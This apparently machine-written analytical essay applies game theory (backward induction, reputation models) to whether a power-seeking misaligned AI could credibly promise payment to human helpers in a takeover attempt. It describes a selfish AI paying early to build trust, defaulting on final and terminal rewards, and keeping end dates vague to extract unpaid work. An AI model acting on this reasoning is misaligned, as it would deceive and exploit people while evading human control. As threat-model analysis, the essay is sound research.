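# Whether staged payments can make an AI's promises to its human helpers credible

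## What an AI might promise its human helpers, and when payment falls due

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Some researchers expect that a sufficiently capable one would try to gain power against human wishes and would need human help for a time. It might offer to pay its helpers. Economists and conflict researchers have long asked what a promise of later payment is worth when no court will enforce it. The question is more pressing here because the AI may soon be much stronger than its helpers.

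### Misaligned AI and its need for people

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* gives the example of a system that ends up wanting to make paperclips and might rebel, escaping human control to make more of them. Misalignment comes in degrees, however. As *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) observes, a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would count as misaligned, but an argument that misaligned systems will disempower humanity needs a much stronger kind of misalignment. The usual argument that a system with a strange goal would seek power, set out in *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), is that power and resources help with almost any goal, so a system might seek them whatever it ultimately wants. This argument doesn't depend on consciousness, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls it a common misconception that only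 a conscious AI could be a threat. It also cites a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that the risk is large or that it is nil. Anyone judging an AI's offer to a helper can leave that dispute open, because they start from an AI that does want power and has begun to make promises.

Such an AI would at first depend on people for labour, chips and electricity. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, measures this dependence with θ, the fraction of its full productivity that an AI would keep if humans contributed nothing. An AI that does not care about people will give up at most the fraction 1 − θ of its resources to secure their cooperation, because that is the most their cooperation adds to its output. This limit falls from three quarters at θ = 0.25 to a tenth at θ = 0.9. Mohseni assumes that θ rises as AI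 becomes more capable. The dependence would end with AI that can do all the work humans do and robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing, but it need not end if new kinds of work for humans keep appearing.

Software most obviously lacks a way to act in the physical world. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) can fill this gap by hiring a person, who can drive cars, move objects and meet other people face to face. RentAHuman, a marketplace for such hiring that opened in February 2026, lets agents search profiles, post jobs, choose among applicants and handle the payment. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reports that one agent helping to run a convention paid a person to bring more beer when it was running low. The article adds that safety activists have often warned that disembodied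 agents could become dangerous by paying people to act for them.

The platform is a modest precedent. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, describes its success as symbolic for now. iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* reports that Iman YeckehZaare, a researcher at MIT, examined 779 job posts and found that 676 were labelled as posted by humans and only 72 as posted by AI agents. He warned that the public data do not allow anyone to check the labels. Clubic's *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains pour agir dans le monde* explains that a human client also stands behind each agent and owes the worker the money under the platform's terms. The platform therefore shows that software can recruit and pay people for errands, but it is no evidence about people who know that they are working for an AI's bid for power.

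A *helper* is a person who knowingly works for an AI that is trying to gain power against human wishes, in return for a promised reward. This excludes people whom the AI deceives about the purpose of a task, and people who would work for nothing because they believe on principle that AI should rule. The reward might be money now, or safety and a favoured position if the AI wins.

In a forum discussion of whether AIs would side with humanity or with other AIs, one commenter described how that calculation might go. The commenter imagined living under the oppression of an alien species with alien values, one that was building AI and was about as good at coordinating as humanity is now. The commenter wrote that they would likely side with the AI systems, expecting a decent chance of getting something in return, because they would expect the aliens to fail to reward them even if individual aliens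 meant well. This is one person's view of an invented situation, meant to explain how an AI might reason about humans. In it, the choice depends on which side the person expects to reward them.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI offers a helper five stages of work. Each stage costs the helper 4, counting effort and the risk of getting caught. Each is worth 10 to the AI, which promises to pay 6 once the stage is complete. The units are arbitrary but could be thousands of dollars.

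Each completed and paid stage leaves the helper 2 better off and the AI 4 better off. If all five stages go as agreed, the helper gains 10 and the AI gains 20, a combined gain of 30 compared with having no deal. In this example, both sides know these numbers, a payment costs the AI exactly what it is worth to the helper, and neither minds waiting.

Any price between 4 and 10 would leave both sides better off, but a price of 6 suits a helper whose access or skill is fairly scarce, though not unique. Mohseni proves that if an AI can buy what it depends on from any of several identical groups of people, the groups bid one another down until each gets only what it would have had with no agreement. By the same logic, an individual helper whom the AI could replace tomorrow should expect an offer barely above 4.

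### When a promise is credible

A *credible promise* is one that will still be in its maker's interest to keep when it falls due. An AI might fully intend to pay the 6 when it offers it, but the promise is not credible if the AI would be better off keeping the money once the work is finished. Even an AI with no sense of honour can make a credible promise if paying will be in its interest.

A *commitment problem* is a failure to make a worthwhile deal because one side cannot bind itself to perform later. In the example, a helper who expects no pay refuses the work, and both sides miss out on the joint gain of 30. Mohseni takes the idea from the theory of conflict, where a side that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to honour the present terms later, so its weakening rival may choose to act early. In his two-period model, humans can halt the AI's development after the first period.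 They do so when they expect the later bargain to leave them worse off than they are now, even if some later division would have suited both sides better than halting. This loss is avoided if the AI can bind itself in the first period to a later share. The helper's situation is a smaller version of the same problem, with one person deciding whether to start work instead of a population deciding whether to let development continue.

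In ordinary trade, third parties can make promises of payment credible. RentAHuman advertises that it holds payments in escrow, meaning that a third party keeps the client's money until the worker meets agreed conditions, such as sending a photograph of the finished job. Clubic notes that this protects the worker against non-payment and the client against paying for nothing. Even so, iProfesional reports that one man who had signed up told *El País* he was never paid for some tasks he accepted and was paid for others only after he insisted. A helper in a takeover attempt would have much less protection. No court would enforce the bargain, an escrow agent would have to join the conspiracy or remain ignorant of it, and an AI that won might be able to seize whatever the agent held.

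The AI's remaining reason to pay is the value of the relationship itself. A *self-enforcing agreement* is one that both sides keep, without a court to enforce it, because of what they would lose in future dealings. Suppose that the helper will stop work for good after one missed payment. When stage one is complete, the AI can keep 6 by refusing to pay, but it then gives up the 16 that it expects to gain from the other four stages, so it pays. This assumes that the later stages will go ahead as promised. The next section shows how that assumption can fail by reasoning backward from the final payment.

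The weak point of any such agreement is its *last period*, the stage after which one side has nothing more to gain from the other. This can come before the final scheduled stage. In the example's five-stage contract, the AI might acquire a robot during stage three that can do the remaining work, which would make stage three the last period. Finding a cheaper person could have the same effect. An AI can stop needing a particular helper long before it stops needing people in general, so a helper who expects the AI to depend on humans for another ten years still knows little about when their own last period will come.

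### Three schedules of payment

The AI could pay the same total of 30 at different times, and the timing decides who loses if the other side stops performing.

*Deferred payment* holds the reward back until late in the relationship or after it ends. In its simplest form, the AI pays nothing during the five stages and 30 afterwards. The helper's risk grows with each stage. After three stages, the helper has spent 12 and the AI owes them 18. After five, the helper has spent 20, and if the AI refuses to pay, the helper loses 20 and the AI gains 50. The AI risks very little, because if the helper quits halfway, it keeps the finished work without having paid for it.

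Under *staged payment*, the arrangement the example began with, the AI pays in instalments, each after a further piece of work. The helper still works before being paid, but is never owed for more than one stage at a time. If the AI fails to pay for stage one, the helper loses 4. If it pays twice and then defaults on stage three, the helper breaks even, having gained 4 on the first two stages and lost 4 on the third. If it defaults only on stage five, the helper ends 4 ahead instead of the expected 10, and the AI ends with 26 instead of the 20 it would have had by paying. If the helper quits between stages, the AI loses its future gains but no money.

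Under *advance payment*, also called front-loaded payment, the AI hands over the reward before the work is done. If it pays all 30 at the start, the helper doesn't risk going unpaid, and the AI bears the risk instead. A helper who disappears immediately keeps the 30, and the AI gets nothing in return. The AI recovers what it paid only when the third stage is complete.

| Schedule | When the AI pays | Most the helper can lose if the AI stops paying | Most the AI can lose if the helper stops working |
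|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred | 30 after stage five | 20 | 0 |
| Staged | 6 after each stage | 4 | 0 |
| Advance | 30 before stage one | 0 | 30 |

The losses in the table are sunk costs. They leave out the gains either side had hoped for and don't account for how likely a default is. A helper might sensibly prefer a deferred payment of 30 from a payer with strong reasons to pay over staged payments from a payer with no such reasons.

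A larger promise can make up for doubt, within limits. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers the reverse bargain, in which humans promise to reward a misaligned AI for its cooperation. It treats credible commitment as a fundamental challenge and concludes that humans would have to offer more generous terms to an AI that was unsure of their follow-through. Likewise, a human helper who sees an even chance of receiving a promised payment of 6 expects 3, and so declines work that costs 4. A promise of 8 raises the expected payment to 4. If the chance is only two in five, the promise must rise to 10, and an AI that honestly meant to pay would then gain nothing from the stage. An AI that meant to cheat could just as easily promise 10 or 1,000, so the size of an offer is poor evidence that the money will come.

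### Instalments and the terminal reward

Besides wages, an AI seeking power can offer a *terminal reward*, which is due only after the helper has stopped being useful, such as a share of the world after the AI's victory. Redwood Research has examined a version in which a misaligned AI that has taken over rewards other AIs that assisted it earlier. An AI could make the same kind of offer to humans, and it can look far more attractive than five payments of 6.

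The AI in the example might also promise 1,000 after victory. A helper who gives the AI one chance in ten of winning, and one chance in ten of paying if it wins, should value that promise at 10, as much as the whole profit from the five stages. If the chance of payment after victory is zero, the promise is worth nothing, however large it is. The helper's decision may therefore depend on whether the chance of payment is very small or zero.

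Instalments and terminal rewards should be judged separately because the AI has different reasons to pay them. An instalment for stage two falls due while the AI still wants stage three, so the AI loses something by withholding it. A terminal reward falls due when the AI wants nothing further from that person and the person has the least power to object. If Anyone Builds It's *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* notes that many people have risen to power and then betrayed backers they no longer needed. Writers disagree about whether an AI would do the same or would pay because a share of the world had become a small sacrifice, and a later section covers this disagreement.

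Paid instalments are also weak evidence that the AI will keep the larger promise. In the forum discussion that produced the remark about siding with AI systems, another participant replied that they would not trust such an agent to keep its word once it held dominant power, even if it had kept its short-term promises while human institutions could still constrain it. Four staged payments made on time could equally come from an AI that always keeps its word or from one that pays only as long as it needs the next stage.

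The helper has to decide which of the promised payments the AI would actually make. This means working out when each payment falls due and what the AI would lose by withholding it then. The offer's wording alone does not show this. In the example, the fifth instalment is 6 units for one completed stage, like the other four, but when it falls due there is no sixth stage for the AI to lose.

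## Reasoning backward from the last payment

### From stage five to stage one

When the helper finishes stage five, the AI has all the work it wanted. Paying the 6 would then gain it nothing, because the helper can punish it only by stopping work, and no work remains. An AI that cares only about its own payoff keeps the money. The helper can foresee this. Working would cost the helper 4 and earn nothing, so the helper refuses stage five.

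Because the helper will refuse stage five whether or not the AI pays for stage four, the AI keeps that payment. Its reason to pay was to get stage five, which is worth 10 to it. The helper foresees this and refuses stage four as well. The AI then has no reason to pay for stage three, and the same reasoning rules out stage two and then stage one. The helper turns the job down at the outset, and neither side gets any of the joint gain of 30.

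*Backward induction* is this method of solving a sequence of decisions by settling the last one first and working back to the start. *Unraveling* is the result here, in which cooperation fails at every stage because both sides expect it to fail at the last. In the earlier calculation, the AI paid for stage one to avoid losing 16 from the other four stages. The arithmetic was correct, but the 16 was never available, because two sides who have thought about stage five will not reach stage two.

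A longer contract doesn't help, because with 500 stages the argument just takes 500 steps to reach the same conclusion. A higher wage doesn't help either, because a selfish AI would rather keep 9 than 6 at the end. How much the AI values the work also doesn't matter. Even if each stage were worth 1,000 to it, it would get nothing in return for the fifth payment.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the chain store

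Economists first worked this argument out for the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. John Nash apparently pointed out in private correspondence, which Merrill Flood quoted in 1952, that repeating the game a fixed number of times changes nothing, even though a player can then punish a defection in one round by defecting in the next. The standard statement of the argument is in Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's *Games and Decisions* (1957). Sugden (1992), in *Inductive Reasoning in Repeated Games*, credits the argument to them and notes that theorists have widely accepted its formal validity ever since.

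Unlike in the textbook game, the two sides of the helper's contract move in turn. The helper works, and then the AI decides whether to pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry calls this turn-taking version the farmer's dilemma and notes that its repeated form shares many features of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The logic is, if anything, easier to follow, because the AI never has to guess what the helper is doing at the same moment.

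Reinhard Selten made the result famous by showing how odd it looks in a longer game. In his story, a chain store has branches in 20 towns, and in each town in turn a rival decides whether to open a competing shop. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, sets out the payoffs. If the rival stays out, it gets 1 and the chain gets 5. If the rival enters, each gets 2 if the chain tolerates it and 0 if the chain starts a price war.

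If the chain reasons backward from the twentieth town, it tolerates every rival. In that town it has no later rival to deter, so it tolerates the entrant and earns 2 rather than fighting and earning 0. The twentieth rival knows this and enters. Nothing the chain does in the nineteenth town can change that, so it tolerates the nineteenth rival too, and so on back to the first. Tolerating all twenty earns the chain 40. Common sense suggests fighting the first few rivals to deter the rest, which would earn 85 if fighting three kept the other seventeen out.

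Like the chain store making its threat, the AI making its promise wants others to believe it will do something costly when it no longer benefits from doing so. Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, the working paper behind his 1978 article, did not think the logic was mistaken. He called the paradox a "disturbing disagreement" between plausible behaviour and game-theoretical reasoning, and thought that only an account of limited rationality could explain how people behave. He still defended backward induction in 1988, when he and John Harsanyi, as quoted by Sugden, called it an essential aspect of rationality in sequential games.

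### What the argument needs

Unraveling starts from the last stage, so both sides must know which stage that is. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) explain that punishment deters only if it is credible, and that players in a commonly known last round have no future punishment to threaten. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) had language models play a prisoner's dilemma for 15 rounds and at first compared their cooperation with the prediction for a known end, which is defection in every round. Pechon-Elkins and Chun later withdrew the comparison because the prompts had told the models the current round but never the total number. When players don't know when the game will end, conditional cooperation can be rational if they think it is likely enough to continue.

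Both sides must also be self-interested, and this must be *common knowledge*, meaning that each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on without limit. If the helper thinks the AI may feel some obligation to pay its debts, or the AI thinks the helper may think so, the backward reasoning fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry points out that even a slight doubt about whether the other player will always defect can make it rational to cooperate for a while. It also reports work on players who ignore very small gains. In a long game, cooperating until the last few rounds comes so close to the best possible result that such players have no reason to do otherwise.

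The last condition is that the final stage must have only one possible outcome between self-interested parties. Each stage of the five-stage contract meets this condition, because on its own it can end only with no work and no pay. Suppose instead that the two sides still have to wind up their dealings after stage five, and that each can do this carefully or hastily. If both are careful, each gains 7. If both are hasty, each gets 0. If only one is careful, that side loses 1. Each side then wants to match the other, so careful winding up and hasty winding up are both stable. The helper can therefore be careful if the AI has paid everything and rush if it hasn't. Withholding the fifth payment would save the AI 6 but lose it the 7 from a careful finish. The AI therefore pays, so the helper works stage five, and the earlier stages are carried out too.

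Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved a general result of this kind. Under weak conditions, a long enough game of fixed length has equilibria whose average payoffs come as close as one likes to any feasible division that gives each player more than that player could secure alone. The condition that matters for the helper is that players have more than one equilibrium payoff in the single round, because the difference between a good ending and a bad one serves as the punishment. Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, found exactly how much the single-round equilibrium payoffs must vary. It can be enough for one player to have two, because the threat of the lower one can change how that player acts, which makes it possible to threaten a second player, and then a third. In his three-player example, one player's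 payoff can vary in a game of any length, another's only in games of at least five rounds, and the last player's only in games of at least nineteen. If no such chain reaches a player, that player gets the single-round payoff however long the game is. In the plain five-stage contract, that payoff is 0 for both sides.

The arrangement depends on how much careful winding up is worth to the AI. If the AI gained only 3 from it, it would give up at most 3 to protect it. The work costs the helper 4, so the AI would not pay any wage the helper would accept, and the arrangement would unravel as before. The punishment is also fragile, because it hurts the helper as much as the AI. After a missed payment, both would do better to forget the debt and wind up carefully anyway, and an AI that expects the helper to relent has no reason to pay.

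Benoît and Krishna later proposed, in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (1998), treating every long relationship as a fixed stretch of play followed by an "end-game" of unspecified form. The result depends on whether the end-game includes a severe enough threat. A prospective helper can apply this by asking what they could still do, after the final piece of work, that the AI would pay to influence. In most versions of the offer, the helper has no such action left.

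### When somebody has already broken the pattern

Suppose the helper took the job anyway, has completed four stages, and has received all four payments. By backward induction, none of this should have happened. Game theorists disagree about whether people who have just seen the reasoning fail should still follow it.

Arguments about backward reasoning mostly concern a game that Rosenthal devised, now called the centipede. In a version that the Stanford Encyclopedia describes, five one-dollar bills lie on a table and two players take turns, each taking one bill or two. The game ends when somebody takes two or the bills run out. If both always take one, the first player ends with 3 dollars and the second with 2. But whoever faces the last two bills will take both, so the player before should take two first. The same reasoning applies to each earlier turn, so a rational first player takes 2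 dollars at once and leaves 3 on the table.

Rosenthal thought this bad advice. A player who has to move at a point the theory rules out has clear evidence that the other player is not following the theory, and Rosenthal asked whether it was sensible to ignore that. He proposed that players assign probabilities to each other's moves, as they would to chance events, and then reason backward. In his example, a player is more likely to make the better choice when more is at stake. At the final move, the chance of continuing is 0.1. One move earlier, stopping is worth 8 and continuing 7.3, so the chance of continuing is 0.22. It keeps rising with each step back, and continuing becomes certain before the analysis reaches the opening move. Rosenthal used the same reasoning to argue that a chain store could keep out a large share of its potential rivals.

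Robert Aumann, by contrast, proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) that if rationality is common knowledge, play follows the backward-induction path in any game where each player sees all earlier moves. One objection is that the proof relies on what players would do after a move that would itself show that rationality was not common knowledge. Aumann answered in *On the Centipede Game* (1998) with a proof that never mentions such moves. If rationality is common knowledge, there is a latest point that play could reach. The player who moves just before it knows that the game will end there, and does better by ending it one move sooner. So the latest point must be the first. The logic of Aumann's original theorem is secure, since Capretta, in *Common Knowledge as a Coinductive Modality*, checked a proof of it with a computer program for verifying mathematics.

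The premise is still disputed. Ken Binmore had argued since 1987 that rational players need not return to the backward-induction strategy once somebody has departed from it. He later accepted, in *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2012), that Aumann's claim holds if "knowledge" is given a suitable new meaning. Balkenborg and Winter showed in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction* that the argument requires each player to know that the players will be rational at later decision points, but not that they were rational at earlier ones.

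This last finding is useful to a helper deciding whether to work at stage five, when the only later decision that matters is whether the AI makes the fifth payment. A selfish AI that expected the helper to keep working would also have made the first four payments, so a surprising start can make it rational to continue through the middle stages. But no belief about the helper's future conduct can make the final payment profitable for the AI. Rosenthal and Aumann disagree about how far back the collapse reaches, but even a helper who agrees with Rosenthal can expect the AI to keep the last 6. Stage five is worth the 4 it costs the helper only if there is at least a two in three chance that the AI will pay anyway, out of scruple or by mistake. The possibility of a scrupulous AI also gives a selfish one a reason to imitate it, which is part of the value of reputation.

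### When nobody knows which stage is the last

Few real arrangements have a final stage fixed in advance. The *continuation probability*, *p*, is the chance that the payer will need the helper for another stage.

Suppose that in each stage the helper works, at a cost of 4, and the AI gains 10. The AI then learns whether it needs another stage, which has probability *p*. If it does, it pays a wage *w* for the stage just finished and the helper continues. If it doesn't, it has no reason to pay, so it leaves without paying. The helper quits for good after one missed payment, and *p* is the same after every stage.

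Write *U* for what the helper expects to gain in total, counting from the start of a stage. The helper spends 4, and with probability *p* receives *w* and is back at the start of a stage with the same prospects as before:

*U* = −4 + *p*(*w* + *U*), which gives *U* = (*pw* − 4) / (1 − *p*)

This is at least zero when *pw* is at least 4, where *p* is the chance that the money comes. The same test applies to any doubtful payment.

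Write *V* for the AI's expected total, counted from the same point:

*V* = 10 + *p*(*V* − *w*), which gives *V* = (10 − *pw*) / (1 − *p*)

Once the AI learns that it needs another stage, it pays if *V* ≥ *w*, which simplifies to *w* ≤ 10. The probability drops out because the AI already knows it needs the stage when it decides. Paying *w* guarantees one more stage, after which the AI is free to leave.

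A workable wage must therefore be between 4/*p* and 10, inclusive. Such a wage exists only if *p* is at least 0.4, the cost of a stage divided by its value to the AI. If the work cost the helper 4 and was worth 100 to the AI, the continuation probability would need to be only 0.04.

With *p* at 0.8 and the wage at 6, the helper expects to work five stages and be paid for four, earning 24 at a cost of 20 for a net gain of 4. The AI expects to gain 50 and pay 24, for a net gain of 26. Their combined gain is 30, the same as if both had kept to the original contract, but the helper's share falls from 10 to 4 because the final stage always goes unpaid. The helper's actual result depends on how long the relationship lasts. There is a 36 per cent chance that it ends after one or two stages and the helper loses money, and a 51 per cent chance that it lasts more than three stages and the helper comes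 out ahead. In the remaining cases it ends after three stages and the helper breaks even.

| Chance the AI needs another stage | Expected stages worked | Expected stages paid | Lowest wage worth accepting | Helper's expected gain at a wage of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 4.4 | 14 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.67 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 8 | −2 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 10 | −2.7 |
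| 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 13.3, more than the AI will pay | −3.1 |

The order of events affects who bears the loss at the end. If the AI must decide whether to pay the wage before it learns whether it needs another stage, it pays as long as *w* is at most 10*p*. The helper is then paid for every stage, including the last, and accepts any wage of 4 or more. At *p* = 0.8 and a wage of 6, the helper's expected gain goes back up to 10. A workable wage still exists only if *p* is at least 0.4, but a helper would much rather deal with an AI that doesn't know, when it decides whether to pay, if the stage is the last.

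Passing the threshold makes the arrangement possible but doesn't guarantee it. If the helper expects no payment and the AI expects no work, neither has a reason to begin, even at *p* = 0.9. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes the same problem in attempts to preserve cooperation when the end is known, where some equilibria have a lot of cooperation and others have almost none.

### Terminal rewards and known dates

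The random ending does not make a terminal reward credible. Suppose the AI pays 6 a stage and also promises 1,000 when it no longer needs the helper. The 1,000 falls due only once the AI knows there is no next stage, so it has nothing to gain by paying. In this model, the AI never pays a terminal reward, even after fifty paid instalments, and a helper should value the promise at zero. The promise therefore cannot make up for a low wage. At *p* = 0.8, an offer of 3 a stage plus 1,000 at the end is worth 2.4 a stage to the helper, whose work costs 4.

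The earlier valuation of the same promise at 10 assumed some chance that a victorious AI would pay. That chance must come from something outside the model, such as the AI caring about keeping its word or the helper still being able to harm the AI in the end-game.

The other difficulty arises if both sides know that after some date *p* will stay below 0.4, perhaps because the AI will have robots by then that can do most of the helper's work. From that date on, no wage satisfies both of them. Varying the wage from stage to stage doesn't help. The AI never pays more than the continued relationship is worth to it, so the most the helper can get for a stage's work is *p* times the joint gain from the stages still to come. With *p* below 0.4, that joint gain is less than 10, so the helper gets less than 4.

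The helper will therefore refuse the first stage after the date. This makes the stage before it the last one, even if *p* was 0.9 at the time. The AI may well want more work, but paying for that last stage cannot get it any, so it does not pay. The helper foresees this and refuses that stage too, and the same reasoning rules out every earlier stage. A known latest date, after which the AI will certainly need nothing, is the special case in which *p* falls to zero.

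Cooperation can unravel even without a fixed end date. Benoît and Krishna, in their 1998 paper, give the example of a prisoner's dilemma that could go on forever but in which the probability of another round drifts down toward one half. Cooperation brings each player 2 a round, and a player who betrays a cooperating partner gets *x* for that round. If *x* is 5, nobody ever cooperates, even when the decline is so slow that each early round is almost certain to be followed by another. This is because a player needs a continuation probability of at least 0.6 to keep cooperating, and the probability eventually falls below that. If *x* is 4, the threshold is 0.5, which the probability approaches but never falls below, so full cooperation is possible if the decline is slow enough. In the running example, a deal is possible today if the probability that the helper will still be needed falls slowly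 toward 0.45, but not if it falls toward 0.35.

Backward induction is less convincing the further off the known end date is. Suppose *p* is 0.95 and there is no known end. At a wage of 6, the helper expects twenty stages and a gain of 34. Now suppose both sides learn that stage 100 will be the last if they reach it. The chance of that is under 1 per cent, yet strict backward induction cuts the gain from 34 to zero. Rosenthal thought it implausible that a firm would behave very differently at the beginning of a long finite contest and at the beginning of an endless one, and he seems right here. The argument requires each side to follow a hundred steps of reasoning and to trust that the other has followed them too. If the end is three stages away, it requires very little of either, and the helper should expect its prediction to hold.

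If only the AI knows when it will stop needing help, the arrangement can run until the end. The AI has reason to pay for each stage while it still expects the helper to do the next one. The helper, not knowing which stage is last, completes it and isn't paid. Telling the helper the date would be honest but would end the deal, so an AI that wants the work has a strong incentive to stay vague about the date.

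### Finding the last period in practice

A helper cannot observe *p*, but can go through the promised payments one at a time and ask how much the AI still expects to gain from that helper after each payment falls due. The last period arrives when that gain drops below the payment.

The gain from keeping the helper depends on the AI's alternatives. Suppose two stages are complete, three remain, and the wage is 6. Keeping the helper brings the AI 4 a stage, or 12 in total. If finding someone else to do the same work for the same wage cost 3, the newcomer would bring it 9. The present helper is then worth only 3 more than the newcomer, so the AI does better to default on the 6 now due and hire the newcomer. If the search cost 8, the AI would do better to pay. When replacing the helper costs almost nothing, the AI has the same incentive to default on the first payment as on the last.

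An AI that falls behind on its payments can have a reason to default before the last one. If it owes 6 after stage four and expects the helper to go on to stage five if paid, it has a reason to pay, because stage five is worth 10 to it. If it has missed a payment and owes 12, it would have to pay more than stage five is worth. A helper who agrees to wait for one instalment may therefore lose two.

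After finding the first payment that fails the test, the helper should cross out that payment and everything scheduled after it, then retest the earlier payments, since some may have passed only because of gains from the stages just removed. If both sides know when the arrangement will end, repeating this crosses out the whole schedule. If they don't, the earlier payments can survive, and the helper should multiply the wage by *p* and count the final stage as worth nothing.

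The content of the work is often a better guide than the schedule to which stage is effectively the last. A stage in which the helper trains a replacement, writes down how the job is done or hands over access that only they had is likely to be a last period, however many stages the contract lists after it, because it leaves the AI able to do without the helper. The payment for such a stage is the most at risk and should be the largest.

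These calculations count only what one helper can still do for the AI. If other people the AI needs would hear about a missed payment, the calculations should also include the help it could lose from them.

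## When the payer's reputation is worth protecting

Backward induction leaves the last helper unpaid because everyone knows that the AI is selfish. But if helpers think the AI might be one that always pays its debts, even when it gains nothing, a selfish AI has a reason to pay, because helpers will keep working for it as long as they might be dealing with an honest one. Kreps and Wilson (1982) showed in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, using Selten's chain store game, that even a tiny doubt of this sort reverses the result for most of a long game.

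### How small the chance can be

Suppose the AI hires ten helpers one after another, each for one stage on the usual terms. The work costs the helper 4, the wage is 6, and the work is worth 10 to the AI. Every helper can see whether the AI paid the earlier ones. The AI is either always-paying or selfish, and only the AI knows which. If it ever defaults, later helpers know it is selfish and won't work for it.

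A selfish AI has no reason to pay the tenth helper. Only an always-paying AI will pay that helper the 6, so the helper works only if the chance of facing one is at least 4/6, or two thirds.

The ninth helper can accept a lower chance that the AI always pays, because a selfish AI may pay the ninth to get free work from the tenth. Suppose that 40 of 90 AIs always pay, and that 20 of the 50 selfish ones pay the ninth helper. Then 60 of the 90 pay the ninth helper, which is two thirds, so the ninth helper is just willing to work. Of those 60, 40 always pay, which is also two thirds, so the tenth helper is just willing too. With fewer than 40 always-paying AIs, no choice by the selfish ones could make both helpers willing, so the ninth helper's threshold is 40/90, or 4/9.

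Each step back multiplies the threshold by 2/3. The eighth helper needs a chance of 30 per cent, the sixth needs 13 per cent, and the first, with ten stages to go, needs about 1.7 per cent. With *n* helpers left, the threshold is the cost of the work divided by the wage, raised to the power *n*. A wage of 8 would lower the first helper's threshold to 0.1 per cent.

In Kreps and Wilson's version, rivals are unsure whether the chain store enjoys price wars. If an even chance of a price war is enough to deter a rival, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chain enjoys them will keep rivals out while more than ten towns remain. On the helpers' terms, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the AI always pays is enough when at least eighteen helpers are still to come. Kreps and Wilson also found that it makes no difference whether the chain faces many rivals once each or one rival many times. The same holds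 for helpers, so the original five-stage contract with one person becomes workable if that person sees at least a 13 per cent chance that the AI always pays.

However, a reputation costs the AI more to maintain than it costs the chain store, because the AI has to pay every helper who trusts it, while a chain that its rivals fear seldom has to fight them.

### Why a selfish AI pays early and cheats late

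Suppose the ten helpers initially believe there is a 10 per cent chance that the AI is the type that always pays. The table shows the relationship for as long as the AI keeps paying.

| Helper | Chance that the AI is always-paying, as the helper sees it | Chance that the helper works | Chance that a selfish AI pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 10% | 100% | 73% |
| 6 | 13% | 60% | 62% |
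| 7 | 20% | 60% | 58% |
| 8 | 30% | 60% | 53% |
| 9 | 44% | 60% | 40% |
| 10 | 67% | 60% | 0% |

A selfish AI always pays the first four helpers, because each payment of 6 secures the next helper's work, which is worth 10. If it were also certain to pay the fifth, the payment would leave the sixth helper's estimate that the AI is honest at 10 per cent, and the sixth would refuse to work, since that helper needs at least 13 per cent. If a selfish AI were certain not to pay the fifth, a payment would prove the AI honest, so a selfish AI would want to pay. The only stable behaviour is to pay sometimes, with a probability that makes a payment raise the next helper's estimate exactly to the threshold.

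From the sixth helper on, each is indifferent between working and refusing. Each works 60 per cent of the time because that makes a payment of 6 equal to the expected value of what it buys, a 60 per cent chance of work worth 10. If one refuses, the AI gets no further chance to prove itself, so all the later ones refuse too. No real helper or AI would hit these percentages, but the pattern of reliable payment followed by growing risk doesn't depend on them.

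A longer sequence only adds helpers who are certain to be paid. With a hundred helpers and the same 10 per cent, a selfish AI is certain to pay the first 94, and the last six face the same odds as the last six in the table.

The early payments are therefore not evidence of honesty, because both kinds of AI make them. The fifth helper in the table has seen four payments and is no surer than the first helper was that the AI is honest. In the sequence of a hundred, the estimate is still 10 per cent after 94 payments. Later payments are some evidence, since some selfish AIs will have defaulted by then, but nine payments in a row raise the estimate only to two thirds, which makes the tenth job barely worth taking. If the helpers had started out 70 per cent sure that the AI was honest, a selfish AI would have paid all of the first nine, and the tenth helper would face a 30 per cent risk of getting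 nothing, the same as with no record.

Economists have found this pattern in other settings. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models people who earn trust by providing reliable information or services, and describes when they benefit from exploiting that trust. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), who study how best to manage and exploit a secret source of intelligence, note that people in such models typically build trust first and exploit it later.

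Early instalments are no better a guide to a terminal reward, since even an AI that always pays 6 will not necessarily pay 1,000.

### What the helpers must be unsure about

The result carries over to the prisoner's dilemma. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) assumed a small chance that one player could play only tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move. They proved that the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit that depends on this chance but not on the length of the game.

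Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 1, mutual defection 0, betrayal 1.5 and being betrayed −1. Suppose also that there is a 10 per cent chance that one player is a tit-for-tat player. By the formula of Kreps and colleagues, if that player is in fact rational, it is certain to imitate tit-for-tat while more than 72 rounds remain, which covers the first 928 rounds of a 1,000-round game. If the chance is 1 per cent, the ceiling rises to 702 rounds. They describe their bounds as loose, so the imitation probably lasts much longer than this.

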